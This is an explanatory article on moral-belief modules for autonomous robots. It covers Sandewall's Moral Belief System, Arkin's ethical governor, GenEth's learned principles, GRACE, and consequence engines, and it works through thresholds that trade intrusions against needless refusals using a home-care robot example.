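# Moral-belief modules in autonomous robots: design, integration, verification and testing

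## What a moral-belief module is and where it sits in a robot

A moral-belief module is a part of a robot's software that stores judgements about right and wrong and uses them to restrict or redirect what the rest of the software proposes to do. These judgements, called moral beliefs, are statements that an action, goal or situation is good, bad, forbidden or required. "Belief" is used here in the programming sense and doesn't imply that the robot has a mind. The computer scientist Erik Sandewall set out the idea in 2019 under the name Moral Belief System. The idea belongs to machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that act ethically on their own. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues surveyed that field in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) and found 49 papers describing 48 such machines.

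Suppose a home-care robot has to fetch an elderly woman's tablets from the bathroom cabinet and bring them to her in the living room. The shortest way to the bathroom leads through the bedroom, where her visiting sister is undressing behind a closed door. Going round by the hall takes a minute longer. Software that ranks plans by time will pick the bedroom route, so the robot opens the door, crosses the room, collects the tablets and delivers them on time. It has done well by every measure in its task description, and nothing has malfunctioned, but it has intruded on the sister. The software contained no statement that walking in on someone undressing is wrong, so nothing counted against the plan.

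### The robot Sandewall described

Sandewall started with the robot and then turned to ethics. He reasoned that a logic of duties is no use to a robot until someone shows how it fits into the whole machine.

His robot has sensors, motors and the driver software for both. Perception software turns the sensor readings into a world model, which is a concise description of the surroundings, and keeps it up to date. In a simple robot, the world model lists a few objects, their features and some relations between them. A more advanced robot's world model also covers distant objects and past and future events. In the flat, the world model would record that the bedroom door is closed, that a person is behind it and that the tablets are in the bathroom.

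A planning and action system chooses what the robot does. It stores a name for each elementary action, such as opening a door, and the procedure that performs it. It also stores names for composite actions, such as fetching the tablets, each with one or more plans. In the simplest case, a plan is a sequence of smaller actions. For every action, the system records how the surroundings are expected to change, using the same categories as perception, so it can compute what the flat will be like with the door open before opening it. An action-suggesting mechanism then proposes candidate actions based on the world model, for instance through rules such as "if medicine is due, fetch it".

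Sandewall allowed for three parts beyond this minimum. A goal-suggesting mechanism proposes states of affairs to bring about, such as the resident having her tablets by eight. A planner builds a composite action that should achieve them, and an evaluation mechanism estimates each suggestion's cost and chance of success. In the flat, the evaluation mechanism favours the bedroom. All these parts together make up the host controller, which is everything in the control software except the moral beliefs.

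Sandewall added to this the Moral Belief System, which consists of a set of value statements and the software that applies them. The value statements label conditions in the robot's world as good or bad, perhaps on a graded scale, and can label actions, goals and plans in the same way. They have to use the world model's vocabulary so that the software can match them against the model.

How the module works depends on the host. If the robot picks from a list of suggested actions, the module filters the list. If the robot has goals and a planner, the module first tests the selected goal against the moral beliefs. If the goal passes, the planner produces one or a few plans. While the host controller weighs their feasibility and the resources they need, the module checks each step for side effects. It disqualifies a plan with an unacceptable side effect or sends it back for amendment. In the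 tablet example, the goal of delivering the tablets passes. A predicted side effect of the bedroom plan is that the robot would be in a room with someone undressing, and a value statement labels that condition bad. The hall plan passes, and the robot delivers the tablets at a minute past eight.

Sandewall noted that the module also depends on the action-suggesting mechanism, which must be able to suggest any action the moral beliefs require. He presented the whole design as an outline on paper.

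He arrived at the design by first asking whether the Universal Declaration of Human Rights could apply to intelligent robots. The Declaration allows the law to limit a person's freedoms to protect other people's rights, so a robot covered by it would need some way to limit itself. The Declaration doesn't define "dignity", so he drew on Pico della Mirandola, who in 1486 tied human dignity to free will, and Kant, who tied it to morality. He combined the two ideas in a component through which the robot restrains its own choices. An engineer can use the design without accepting any of this reasoning.

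### Goals, tasks and motor actions

Robot controllers vary, but most can be described as having three layers. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues illustrate these in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* with a robot that fetches a beer. The top layer generates the goal of retrieving the beer from the fridge. The middle layer breaks that goal into tasks, including moving to the fridge and opening the door. The bottom layer turns each task into motor actions such as moving forward or raising an arm.

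A moral-belief module can intervene at any of these levels, but it can detect different problems at each. At the goal level, it can refuse a whole errand, such as reading the visitor's letters, but it cannot tell that "bring the tablets" will take the robot into the bedroom, because the goal doesn't include a route. The bedroom first appears at the task level. At the level of motor actions, the module can still stop the robot at the threshold, but it has to infer from the wheels' movement that the robot is about to enter a bedroom. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor (2009) is the best-known early module that blocks forbidden actions before the robot carries them out.

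Bremner and colleagues put their ethical layer between tasks and motor actions. It receives the tasks that the host controller suggests and passes on the most acceptable one. They chose this position because describing the robot's behaviour as tasks best suited their code of ethics, for which they used Asimov's three laws of robotics as a convenient stand-in. By the same reasoning, a module with a belief about bedrooms needs to sit where the proposals it receives include whether a bedroom is involved.

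### Beliefs, rules and results

Bremner's group wrote the decision-making part of their layer as a BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) agent, a kind of program used throughout this field. Beliefs are the program's information about its surroundings, which may be wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. The programmer also supplies rules, each with a condition and a body. The program repeatedly takes in new information as beliefs, looks for a rule whose condition holds, and executes that rule's body. Most beliefs in such a program concern plain facts ("the bedroom door is closed"), and the moral content is usually in the rules.

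This approach is attractive because a person can see why the program made a choice by looking up which beliefs it held and which rule it applied. Bremner and colleagues think such explanations are often hard to extract from a numerical score of outcomes and virtually impossible to extract from a neural network.

Moral rules are either prohibitions or obligations. A prohibition is a rule against doing something, such as entering an occupied bedroom without permission. An obligation is a rule that requires the robot to act, such as calling for help if someone has fallen and does not answer. The difference matters for design because a module can enforce a prohibition by removing options from the robot's list of possible actions, but removing options cannot make the robot call for help if that action was never on the list.

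A module can judge an action by how much well-being it produces (consequentialism) or by whether it conforms to duties or rules (deontology). A deontological module would reject the bedroom route however badly the resident needs her tablets. A consequentialist module would weigh the sister's embarrassment against the harm of a late dose, and for some medicines it would choose the bedroom route. Sandewall's value statements allow both approaches, since a label on an action works like a rule and a label on a condition works like a judgment of results. He did not specify which should take priority when they conflict.

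### The case for a separate module

One could instead build a robot with no identifiable module at all, by training a single system to fetch tablets and behave decently at once. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, argue that this is a mistake. They begin with a standard description of an artificial agent. At each time step *t* it updates an internal state *b* from its latest observation *o*, and a function π, called the policy, selects an action *a*:

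*b*ₜ = *u*(*b*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),  *a*ₜ = π(*b*ₜ)

In a system trained as one piece, the policy π determines both how to reach the bathroom quickly and whether to go through an occupied bedroom. They call this the flattening problem. When such a robot does enter the bedroom, nobody can tell whether it failed to detect the sister or had learned no reason to stay out. Good behaviour learned in the training flats may disappear in a flat with an unfamiliar layout. If the sister complains, there is no specific statement she can ask someone to change. Anyone checking whether the robot respects privacy has to check the entire policy. Their architecture, GRACE, avoids this by assigning moral reasoning, the choice of actions and enforcement to three separate modules.

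The argument about correction seems like common sense to most engineers, because with a separate module they can add a line about bedrooms without changing the navigation software.

The more concrete argument for a separate layer is that engineers can verify it independently of the rest of the controller, as Bremner and colleagues did with theirs. They say such a proof can show that a robot acts for the right reasons, given the information it has, but not that it will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world. For example, if the world model wrongly records the bedroom as empty, even a verified module will let the robot in.

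### The case for weaving moral reasoning into the robot

Criticism of separate modules starts from that limit. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* argues that much of the difficulty lies outside the module, because even with a perfect black-box ethical reasoner, the robot would still have to translate low-level perceptions into the morally relevant facts that the reasoner takes as input.

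Bremner and colleagues point out another problem, which is that a layer that can only veto is limited to judging what the host controller proposes. If the sister faints while the controller is planning errands, every proposal may be permissible, but none will help her. In an earlier approach, the controller proposed all possible tasks, which was feasible because the experimenters had divided the arena into grid squares. A flat offers too many possibilities for that, and rewriting the controller also gives up the independent testing that justified the separate layer. Bremner and colleagues therefore put a second planner inside the ethical layer to generate alternatives only when all the host's tasks fail the ethical test. This planner relies on a shortcut made for their experiment, which they concede does not generalise well.

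Others conclude that moral reasoning should be part of the architecture from the beginning. *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (2016) makes it integral to DIARC, a general control architecture for robots, on the ground that moral norms will shape what people expect of social robots. In *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026), Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo reject the standalone module in favour of rules that rewrite the robot's task list while it carries out the tasks.

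They tested this on a simulated rescue vehicle in a 20-by-20 grid. The user assigns it one of five victims, and it must reach each victim within 45 time units. Entering a hazard zone violates a norm. All versions of the vehicle share the same planner and differ only in their rewriting rules. One version, which combines utilitarian and deontic rules, diverts to an extra victim if that victim is outside the hazard zones and the detour raises a score. The score adds 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person aboard, and subtracts 100 for each death. It also subtracts time and exposure to hazards. A "dutiful" version also requires that the vehicle still be able to save the assigned victim after the detour.

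Across 1,000 random scenarios in which hazard zones added no time, neither version ever entered the zones. The dutiful version completed the assigned rescue in 81.1% of runs, compared with 50.7% for the version without the extra condition. It also rescued more people per run, 1.54 compared with 1.36.

The condition that made the difference concerns the rest of the plan, so a filter that sees one action at a time could not apply it. This is a good reason to give moral reasoning access to the planner. It is a weaker argument against separate modules, because no version in the comparison had one, and a separate module could check the same condition by querying the planner. The dutiful version was also limited to one extra rescue per mission, which makes the comparison slightly less clear. Designers can decide where to keep the moral beliefs separately from how much of the host controller the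 module can consult. Sandewall's design already combines a single store of beliefs with checks on goals, plans and actions.

### Whether to build one at all

Patrick Hew argued in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2015) that such agents are "a low prospect". He traces a machine's rules back to their supplier, then to whoever supplied the supplier, and so on. If every chain ends with a human outside the system, the machine deserves neither praise nor blame. A mousetrap fails this test because a human supplied its rules directly. Machine-learning systems and programs that modify themselves also fail, because the part that does the learning or modifying stays as a programmer wrote it. Sandewall took Hew to be doubting machine ethics in general, which is broader than Hew's claim, and answered that information technology has made large departures before.

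A module that applies human-written beliefs therefore falls in the same category as the mousetrap, and Hew's argument does not show that it is infeasible. The argument does imply that when the home-care robot walks in on the sister, the humans behind its rules are fully responsible for what it does.

van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, object to the whole undertaking. They mean robots that reason morally without a human's input at the time, on matters that go beyond safety. Lawn mowers have guards over their blades and lift doors have sensors, they point out, and no one proposes to give either of them ethics. If a machine is too complex to predict, one can restrict where it operates: the surprising moves of the Go program AlphaGo hurt nobody, since they stay on the board. They also doubt that designers can say what a good robot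 would do. An elderly person asks for a fourth glass of wine, and it is unclear whether fetching it is misuse of the robot or proper service. They would call these machines safe robots, drop the word "moral", and place a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

In reply to the critique, the machine ethicists Anderson, Neely and colleagues (2019) agreed that the research is worth doing but disagreed among themselves about why. The wine example may give a better answer. A robot with no module will fetch the fourth glass, or will refuse because a designer set a limit of three, and in both cases somebody has settled a moral question without writing it down. Tolmeijer and colleagues similarly point out that keeping machines from acting where people disagree is a decision that also has a moral side.

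The comparison with blade guards is harder to dismiss, and Sandewall accepts a version of it. He wrote that if designers can work through all the relevant considerations in advance, they may as well preprogram the behaviour and do without the module. A lock on a medicine drawer, for example, works without moral beliefs. A fixed rule works less well for the bedroom. Never opening a closed bedroom door would have spared the sister, but it would also keep the robot in the hall if the resident fell behind that door. Designers could add exceptions for cries for help and for a thud followed by silence, but they would still have to decide what the robot should do when a visitor sleeps through its knocking.

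The argument for the module is that such cases arise in a home faster than a designer can list them. Sandewall worried about his own proposal for the same reason, since nobody can know beforehand that the module's interventions will do good in situations nobody can predict. He wanted robots of this kind to come into use slowly.

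## Writing moral beliefs in terms a robot can recognise

The first step in building a moral-belief module is to fill it with beliefs. Everyone in the flat could agree to the belief "do not enter an occupied bathroom unless someone is in danger" and apply it without much thought. A program needs the belief in a form it can compare with the world model, and there are at least four such forms.

| Form | The bathroom belief in that form |
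|---|---|
| Label on a situation | *Bad:* the robot and a person are both in the bathroom, and nobody is in danger |
| Prohibition with a condition | *Forbidden:* entering the bathroom, if it is occupied and nobody is in danger |
| Severity score | Entering an occupied bathroom: −2. Leaving a person in danger without help: −10 |
| Rule with exceptions | If the bathroom is occupied, stay out. If someone inside is in danger, go in. The second rule outranks the first |

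### What each form can express

Labelling a situation as good or bad is the closest form to Sandewall's value statements. The label applies however the situation arises. If the resident walks in while the robot is wiping the bathroom floor, the label applies at once, whereas a prohibition on entering an occupied bathroom does not, because the room was empty when the robot went in. But a label does not specify an action, so the software still has to work out whether leaving, waiting or speaking up would end the bad situation. A plain good-or-bad label also does not distinguish a glimpse through the door from ten minutes in the room, though a graded one would.

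A prohibition attaches to an action, and its condition is either true or false, so software can test it quickly and a person can check it by reading it. For example, a rule might forbid a robot to enter an occupied bathroom unless someone is in danger. To write that condition, the designer has to decide who "someone" is, which the English sentence leaves open. If the word covers anybody in the flat, a resident choking in the kitchen makes it permissible for the robot to walk in on her sister in the bath. That makes sense if the robot is fetching the sister to help, but not if it has come for towels. If the word covers only people in the bathroom, the robot may not go in to fetch her. Under either definition, danger only lifts the ban, and a separate obligation is needed to send the robot in.

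Severity scores put an intrusion on the same scale as other harms, so the module can compare it with a late dose or a person left lying on the floor. But a plain sum of scores cannot express a firm limit. If an intrusion counts −2 and delivering a clean towel counts +0.1, then delivering twenty-one towels justifies an intrusion, and a larger penalty only increases the number of towels needed. Nobody can tell from "−2" whether its author was thinking of embarrassment, the law or complaints to the manufacturer.

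The fourth form keeps the general rule separate from its exceptions. Jahn and colleagues use it in GRACE, where each rule links a type of fact to a type of action and has a blank to fill in, as in "if data X is private, protect X". One rule about occupied rooms would therefore cover the bathroom, the bedroom and any guest room. In their running example, an AI therapist's rule on private data stops it from disclosing where a suicidal patient is heading. Adding a second, higher-priority rule to report foreseeable harm solves this without changing the first. The drawback is that nobody can tell what the robot will do from one rule alone, because another rule may override it.

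This last form seems the best fit for the bathroom belief, because the sentence already contains one "unless" and a household will soon think of others. Some recent robots keep such sentences in ordinary language and use a language model to interpret them. This avoids the translation, but the robot still has to detect whether anybody is in the bathroom.

### What to store beside the logic

Arkin's ethical governor stores each moral belief, which Arkin calls a constraint, as a record with seven fields. The prototype controlled a simulated armed drone, but the same record format would also work for a robot in a flat.

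| Field | Use in Arkin's governor | Bathroom version |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Separates prohibitions from obligations | Prohibition |
| Origin | Names the law or order behind the constraint | Agreement with the resident |
| Brief description | Gives operators a short name | Occupied bathroom |
| Full description | Sets out the rule in ordinary words | The robot stays out while someone is using the bathroom, unless that person is in danger |
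| Active | Switches the constraint on or off for a mission | Yes |
| Class | Lets the governor apply constraints in order, for example those on proportionality together | Privacy |
| Logical form | Holds the condition that the software tests | Bathroom AND occupied AND NOT danger inside |

The origin and the two descriptions have no effect on the governor's decision. Arkin's group included them so that an operator, or the drone's planning software, could look up why the governor had blocked an attack. In a home, they would let the robot tell the resident why her towels are still in the hall.

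They also let a reader check the translation from words into logic. In the group's sample constraint, the full description prohibits attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art and science. The logical form is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", so it blocks an attack on any identified target near a landmark, whether or not the landmark itself is the target. In one demonstration, the drone came across enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor stopped it from firing because the cemetery was classed as a cultural landmark, although the description doesn't mention cemeteries. The programmers had widened the rule twice, perhaps wisely, and a reader can notice this only by comparing the description with the logic. The record doesn't specify how many metres count as proximity.

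The record has no mechanism for keeping its fields consistent. If a technician changes the logical form so that the robot can check on the resident at night but forgets to update the description, the robot will keep giving an explanation that is no longer true.

### Law, codes and broad rights

Tolmeijer and colleagues follow a standard practice and divide machine ethics into top-down approaches, which start from a theory, bottom-up approaches, which rely on learning, and hybrids of the two. A designer deciding where a robot's moral beliefs should come from faces much the same choice.

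Arkin took his constraints from the laws of war and from rules of engagement, the orders that limit the use of force on a particular mission. These sources have authority and make the origin field easy to fill in. Designers of robots for private homes have far fewer such sources. Professional codes supply some duties, such as confidentiality, but Jahn and colleagues argue that the situations a therapy program may face are too varied for any list of rules to cover in advance.

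Companies have started to write their own guidance. Berlinger et al. (2026) analyse a document from Intuition Robotics, which makes a companion robot for older people living alone. Two of the paper's authors drafted or contributed to the company's documents. The guidance is for the staff who develop the product and for the public, so it is not yet in a form a module could apply.

Sandewall advised people to "compile" the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by hand into value statements and behaviour rules, because he thought it would be too hard for the software to work out what follows from the articles themselves. Article 12, for instance, protects people from "arbitrary interference" with their privacy. A person compiling it for the home-care robot would have to decide that it covers bathrooms, bedrooms and letters, and that going in to help someone who has collapsed is not arbitrary.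 One article might yield dozens of rules, each containing a decision that isn't in the Declaration.

He also proposed a check on the finished set, based on Kant's principle of universalisability, under which the module should contain only value statements that nearly all humans and robots could adopt without significant bad results. The bathroom belief passes because of its exception, without which everyone who collapsed in a bathroom would be left there.

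### Principles learned from cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, ask ethicists which of two actions is right in particular cases, then use a program, GenEth, to find a principle that fits the answers. They hold that ethicists agree about many such cases, and that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree.

GenEth represents an action as a list of whole numbers, one for each duty. A number is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if the action violates it. The program compares two actions by subtracting one list from the other. Anderson and Anderson's *GENETH* (2013) works through a dilemma the home-care robot could face, in which a patient refuses a medicine and the robot must decide whether to notify an overseer.

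In the first case, the patient will be harmed without the medicine, and the ethicist's answer is to notify. GenEth infers from this a duty to minimise harm, with +1 for notifying and −1 for not notifying. In the second case, the medicine would only make the patient slightly more comfortable, and the answer is not to notify. Benefit alone cannot explain that answer, so GenEth prompts the ethicist for another feature, and the ethicist adds respect for the patient's autonomy. The third case differs from the second only in that the benefit is considerable, and the answer is to notify. The two cases have the same values on the existing scale but opposite answers. GenEth flags the contradiction, and the ethicist resolves it by widening the benefit scale from ±1 to ±2.

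GenEth learns by inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. It creates the incorrect examples by swapping the two actions in each case. It starts with a principle that covers every pair in either order, then raises the minimum difference required for each duty until the principle no longer covers the swapped pairs. If this also excludes a correct case, GenEth adds an alternative clause to cover it.

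Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, print a principle for this dilemma. Write Δ for how much better action *a* does than action *b* on a duty. Then *a* is preferable to *b* if

Δharm ≥ 1, or
Δbenefit ≥ 3, or
(Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1).

Here a positive Δharm means that *a* prevents more harm. In words, the robot should notify the overseer if doing so prevents harm or brings a considerable benefit. Otherwise, it should respect the refusal. Three cases were enough for GenEth to match the answers of a principle from the Andersons' earlier work on medical decisions. That work had used four of the 18 possible cases, and ethicists' judgements confirmed the result in the other 14.

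The principle learned from three cases has gaps, however. If two actions differ only in that one gives the patient a small benefit, Δbenefit is +2 or −2 and the other differences are zero. The third clause accepts this pair in both orders, so the principle ranks the actions as equal. In the Andersons' design the robot may then pick either, and it could withhold the benefit for no reason. GenEth had no example of such a choice, because the patient's autonomy was at stake in all three training cases. The Andersons call the principle's answers to new cases provisional, and they later added a fourth case, in which the patient doesn't respond to the reminder at all and the right action is to notify even though the benefit is small.

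In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) used six cases of a different dilemma, whether a car should take control from its driver. The principle learned from them has five clauses. Roughly, the car should take over to stay in its lane, to avoid a collision or to prevent imminent harm to people. It should also stop a driver from speeding unless that would add to such harm, as it would if the driver were rushing a passenger to hospital. Otherwise the driver keeps control.

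They prefer clauses to weights because each clause can be traced to the cases behind it. Their other reason is that simple weights cannot capture how duties interact, which they report having proved earlier. The six driving cases do not demonstrate this, because weights of 2 each for lane-keeping and imminent harm, and 1 each for the other three duties, pick the right action in all six.

The Andersons tested GenEth's principles by putting 28 questions from four domains to five ethicists. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. However, about 60% of the questions were training cases, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85%. That is decent agreement, but it was on written dilemmas whose features a human had already picked out,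 which a robot has to do for itself.

Other designers have tried to avoid the need for consensus. Chen, Arkin and colleagues note in *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction* that people do not agree on a correct moral theory, and they guide their robot with cases drawn from several theories. Another model, Delphi, learned from 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements. Jahn and colleagues report that it predicted moral judgements with high accuracy but had systematic biases.

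### From words to sensors

The Andersons first tried their method on a prototype built around Nao, a small humanoid robot. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) describes an eldercare version with seven duties and six actions: charge, remind, engage, warn, notify and seek a task. In its worked example, reminding the patient scores +1 for honouring commitments and −1 for staying ready, while charging the battery scores the reverse; the principle selects reminding. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes running the method in simulation and on a real robot.

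All the scores depend on ten perceptions, including "low battery", "refused medication" and "persistent immobility". Harm is one of the seven duties but not one of the ten perceptions, because the robot cannot sense it. In an early version of the system, a doctor entered the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could do and the number of hours before that harm set in. The program used these figures to calculate a harm score, which it raised as the hours went by.

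Grounding means linking each word in a belief to something the robot can detect. In the bathroom belief, "bathroom" is easy to ground, since someone can mark it on the robot's map. "Occupied" might mean that the door is shut and the light is on, or that a microphone has picked up running water. Each sign is fallible, because people leave lights on when they go out and sometimes sit quietly in the dark. "In danger" is harder still, because a thud may come from a fall or from a dropped shampoo bottle.

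Arkin's design handles such doubt numerically. The perception software classifies each relevant thing it detects, for instance as a combatant, and attaches a certainty value λ. People set a threshold τ for each class before the mission. If λ for a possible target is below τ, the governor doesn't permit an attack, though the drone may manoeuvre to get a better view. Arkin's group acknowledged that the scheme assumes the perception software can identify targets accurately and measure its own uncertainty in war.

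When a robot is deciding whether to fire a weapon, doubt about the target counts against acting. In the bathroom belief, doubt can count for or against entering, depending on the wording. "Do not enter if the room is occupied" lets the robot in when it can't tell whether anyone is there, while "Do not enter unless the room is empty" keeps it out. The two rules mean the same to a person who can see into the room. Arkin's cultural-landmark constraint has the first, more permissive form. It doesn't apply when there is no evidence of a landmark nearby, even if a landmark is there but missing from the map.

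### When a movement counts as entering

The verb "enter" also needs grounding, because a robot's motors take commands such as "drive forward at 0.3 metres per second for two seconds", and none of these commands is called "enter". Jahn and colleagues separate primitive actions, which the machine executes directly, from macro actions, which are sequences of primitive actions and the states they lead to. A moral belief concerns a type of macro action, such as respecting someone's privacy, rather than a single command or one particular sequence. Many different sequences can belong to the same type.

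The philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that the same movement can be described as moving a finger, pulling a trigger and committing murder. Which descriptions fit a robot's movement can depend on facts outside the robot. In the therapy example, calling a number counts as reporting a risk of harm only if the number belongs to an emergency service.

A designer could define entering as the moment when any part of the robot crosses the line of the bathroom doorway. A program can test that exactly if the robot can determine its own position. But a robot could still intrude without crossing the line, by opening the door and pointing its camera inside. If the definition changes to "a person inside comes into the camera's view", the robot can only be sure that it has broken the rule after doing so. The module therefore needs to predict whether a command, given the robot's current position, will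 probably lead to a sequence of the forbidden type. Jahn and colleagues accept that in some settings such a check is probabilistic at best. Whether pushing the door open exposes the sister, for example, depends on where she is standing.

It therefore makes sense to describe moral beliefs in terms of things the robot's sensors can detect. "Do not open a closed bathroom door without knocking and waiting for an answer" covers fewer situations than "respect privacy", but a robot can detect a door, a knock and ten seconds of silence.

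### Where to set the threshold

Suppose the robot plans to enter a bathroom 1,000 times, and the bathroom is occupied 100 of those times, never by anyone in danger. The robot's detector recognises that someone is there 95% of the time when the bathroom is occupied, and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when it is empty. The robot then stays out 95 of the times the bathroom is occupied and walks in on someone the other five times. It also stays out 45 of the 900 times the bathroom is empty.

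The five intrusions are missed violations, in which the module allows an action that its beliefs forbid. The 45 needless refusals are false vetoes, in which the module blocks an action that its beliefs allow. People in the flat will probably notice the false vetoes first, because the bathroom is empty in about a third of the robot's 140 refusals. If bathrooms were occupied on only one visit in 100, the same detector would produce roughly 60 refusals, and five in six of them would be needless.

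The designer can move the threshold, which is the certainty that someone is inside at which the robot refuses to enter. Lowering it makes the robot refuse on weaker evidence. With invented but plausible figures for the detector, the results look like this:

| Threshold | Occupied rooms caught | False alarms on empty rooms | Intrusions | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 17% | 1 | 153 |
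| Middle | 95% | 5% | 5 | 45 |
| High | 80% | 1% | 20 | 9 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle prevents 15 intrusions but adds 36 refusals, or 2.4 for each intrusion prevented. Lowering it from middle to low prevents only four more intrusions and adds another 108 refusals, or 27 for each. So the low setting makes sense only for someone who thinks that walking in on a person is at least 27 times as bad as leaving a towel undelivered.

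That is a moral judgement, and the belief as written doesn't contain it. Suppose an intrusion is *k* times as bad as a needless refusal, and *p* is the probability that the room is occupied. Going in has an expected cost of *pk* and staying out has one of 1 − *p*, so the robot should refuse when

*p* > 1 / (1 + *k*).

If *k* is 9, the robot should refuse whenever the chance that somebody is inside exceeds 10%. Setting a threshold for a flat prohibition therefore gives it a severity score, even if it seemed to have none. The formula also needs well-calibrated probabilities. If the detector reports a 5% chance for rooms that are occupied a quarter of the time, the robot will intrude far more often than the household agreed to.

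Gathering better evidence helps more than adjusting the threshold. The robot could knock before entering any room the detector clears, much as Arkin's drone could manoeuvre for a better view. If people answer in four of the five occupied rooms the detector missed, intrusions fall from five to one while needless refusals stay at 45. With the low threshold, the same result took 153 refusals. The gain will be smaller if the people the detector misses are also the least likely to answer, such as someone dozing in the bath.

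The exception for danger requires a second detector, which makes its own errors. Suppose it wrongly signals danger in 2% of occupied bathrooms. The robot will then intrude on about two of the 95 people whose privacy the first detector would have protected. A higher danger threshold would prevent these intrusions, but it would also make the robot more likely to wait outside while somebody lies on the floor. That mistake is much worse, so the threshold should be low, even though the household will have to accept a few unnecessary rescues.

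## Checking actions before the robot carries them out

A moral belief has no effect until some part of the software compares it with what the robot is about to do. The simplest time to do this is just before the robot acts. Arkin's ethical governor checks proposed actions at this point and blocks any that break a rule. A few years later, Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built the consequence engine, which simulates each available action and compares the harm that would follow. Bremner and colleagues developed that engine into an ethical layer that can also propose actions of its own.

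### Blocking a forbidden action

Arkin took the word "governor" from the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. The software version sits between the drone's controller and its motors and weapons. It examines only proposals to use lethal force, each in four steps.

1. It collects evidence. It turns sensor readings, the proposed attack and the mission's boundaries into short logical statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone". It rebuilds this list for every new proposal.
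2. It tests the prohibitions. If the condition of even one active prohibition holds, it refuses the attack.
3. It tests the obligations. At least one active obligation, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", has to apply. If none does, the drone holds its fire even though nothing forbids the attack.
4. It checks proportionality. Starting with the most effective weapon, it searches for the release position that would destroy the target with the least collateral damage, and skips any position that breaks a prohibition. If the damage is still too high for the target's military importance, it tries a less effective weapon. When it runs out of weapons, it refuses.

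Because of the third step, the drone must have a reason to fire as well as no reason not to. The same rule would be absurd for most of what a home-care robot does, since the robot would need a duty to justify carrying a towel, but it might suit a few serious actions, such as locking a door with someone inside.

After a refusal, the governor replaces the attack with a harmless action. In the prototype, the drone carries on with its mission. The governor also alerts the operator and sends the planner the constraint that caused the refusal, so that it can look for another plan. For example, if a home-care robot stopped outside an occupied bathroom, a planner that had the reason could have the robot leave the towels by the door, while a planner without it would probably propose going in again a second later.

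In the simulated cemetery scenario, the governor refused the attack on the funeral at the second step, and the drone flew on. In another scenario, which reached the fourth step, a convoy stood close to a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release position that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

Arkin's group did not measure how often the governor was right in these demonstrations. They set the controller to attack every enemy it identified so that the governor would have attacks to stop, and they made up the weapons' figures. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, add that the scenarios supplied the relevant facts in advance. The logic ran as intended, but nobody tested it with wrong evidence, so the results don't show how often the governor would miss violations or block permitted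 actions.

### Comparing what would happen

The governor checks whether a proposed action matches a description of a forbidden one. This works badly when the harm comes from what somebody else is doing. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) imagine a robot near a hole in the ground and a human walking towards the hole. No rule forbids the robot to turn left and continue with its task, but if it does, the human falls in.

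Their consequence engine starts from the current positions of the robot and the human, and simulates what would happen to both under each action the robot could take next. It then scores the outcomes for harm. In their example, 0 means safe, 4 a low-speed collision and 10 a fall into the hole. The engine runs alongside the host controller and passes its scores to the part that selects actions.

Under the original rule for using the scores, if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the human. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) turned this rule into a general filtering procedure. The designer lists the affected parties in order of priority, here humans and then robots. For the first party, the engine adds up the harm scores under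 each action and keeps only the actions with the lowest sum. It then repeats this for the next party with the remaining actions.

In symbols, let *S*ₚ(*a*) be the total harm to party *p* if the robot takes action *a*. From a set of actions *A*, the filter for party *p* keeps

{ *a* ∈ *A* : *S*ₚ(*a*) ≤ *S*ₚ(*b*) for every *b* ∈ *A* }.

The host controller chooses among the survivors by its own standard, such as which action brings the robot closest to its goal.

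The table covers three of the robot's actions. The middle column has the scores that Winfield and colleagues gave for the case where a human is walking towards the hole. The last column is for a modified case where the human is standing safely to the robot's right.

| Robot's action | Human walking towards the hole | Human standing safely on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Human 10, robot 0 | Human 0, robot 0 |
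| Go straight ahead | Human 10, robot 10 | Human 0, robot 10 |
| Turn right | Human 4, robot 4 | Human 4, robot 4 |

When the human is walking towards the hole, turning right has the lowest human score, 4, so it is the only action the first pass keeps. The robot therefore bumps into the human to prevent the fall, regardless of its own score of 4. When the human is standing safely, turning left and going straight ahead both have a human score of 0, and the first pass drops turning right because it would cause a needless collision. The second pass then compares the robot's own scores for the two remaining actions, 0 and 10, and keeps the left turn.

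The engine evaluates the consequences of standing still, as it does for any other action, whereas the governor uses inaction as the safe fallback. Winfield and colleagues give standing still 0 for the robot and 10 for the walking human, the same as turning left.

The formal version also fixes a gap in the original rule. If two actions would save the human equally well but one would drop the robot into the hole, the original rule accepts both. The filter also compares the robot's scores and rejects the action that would wreck the robot.

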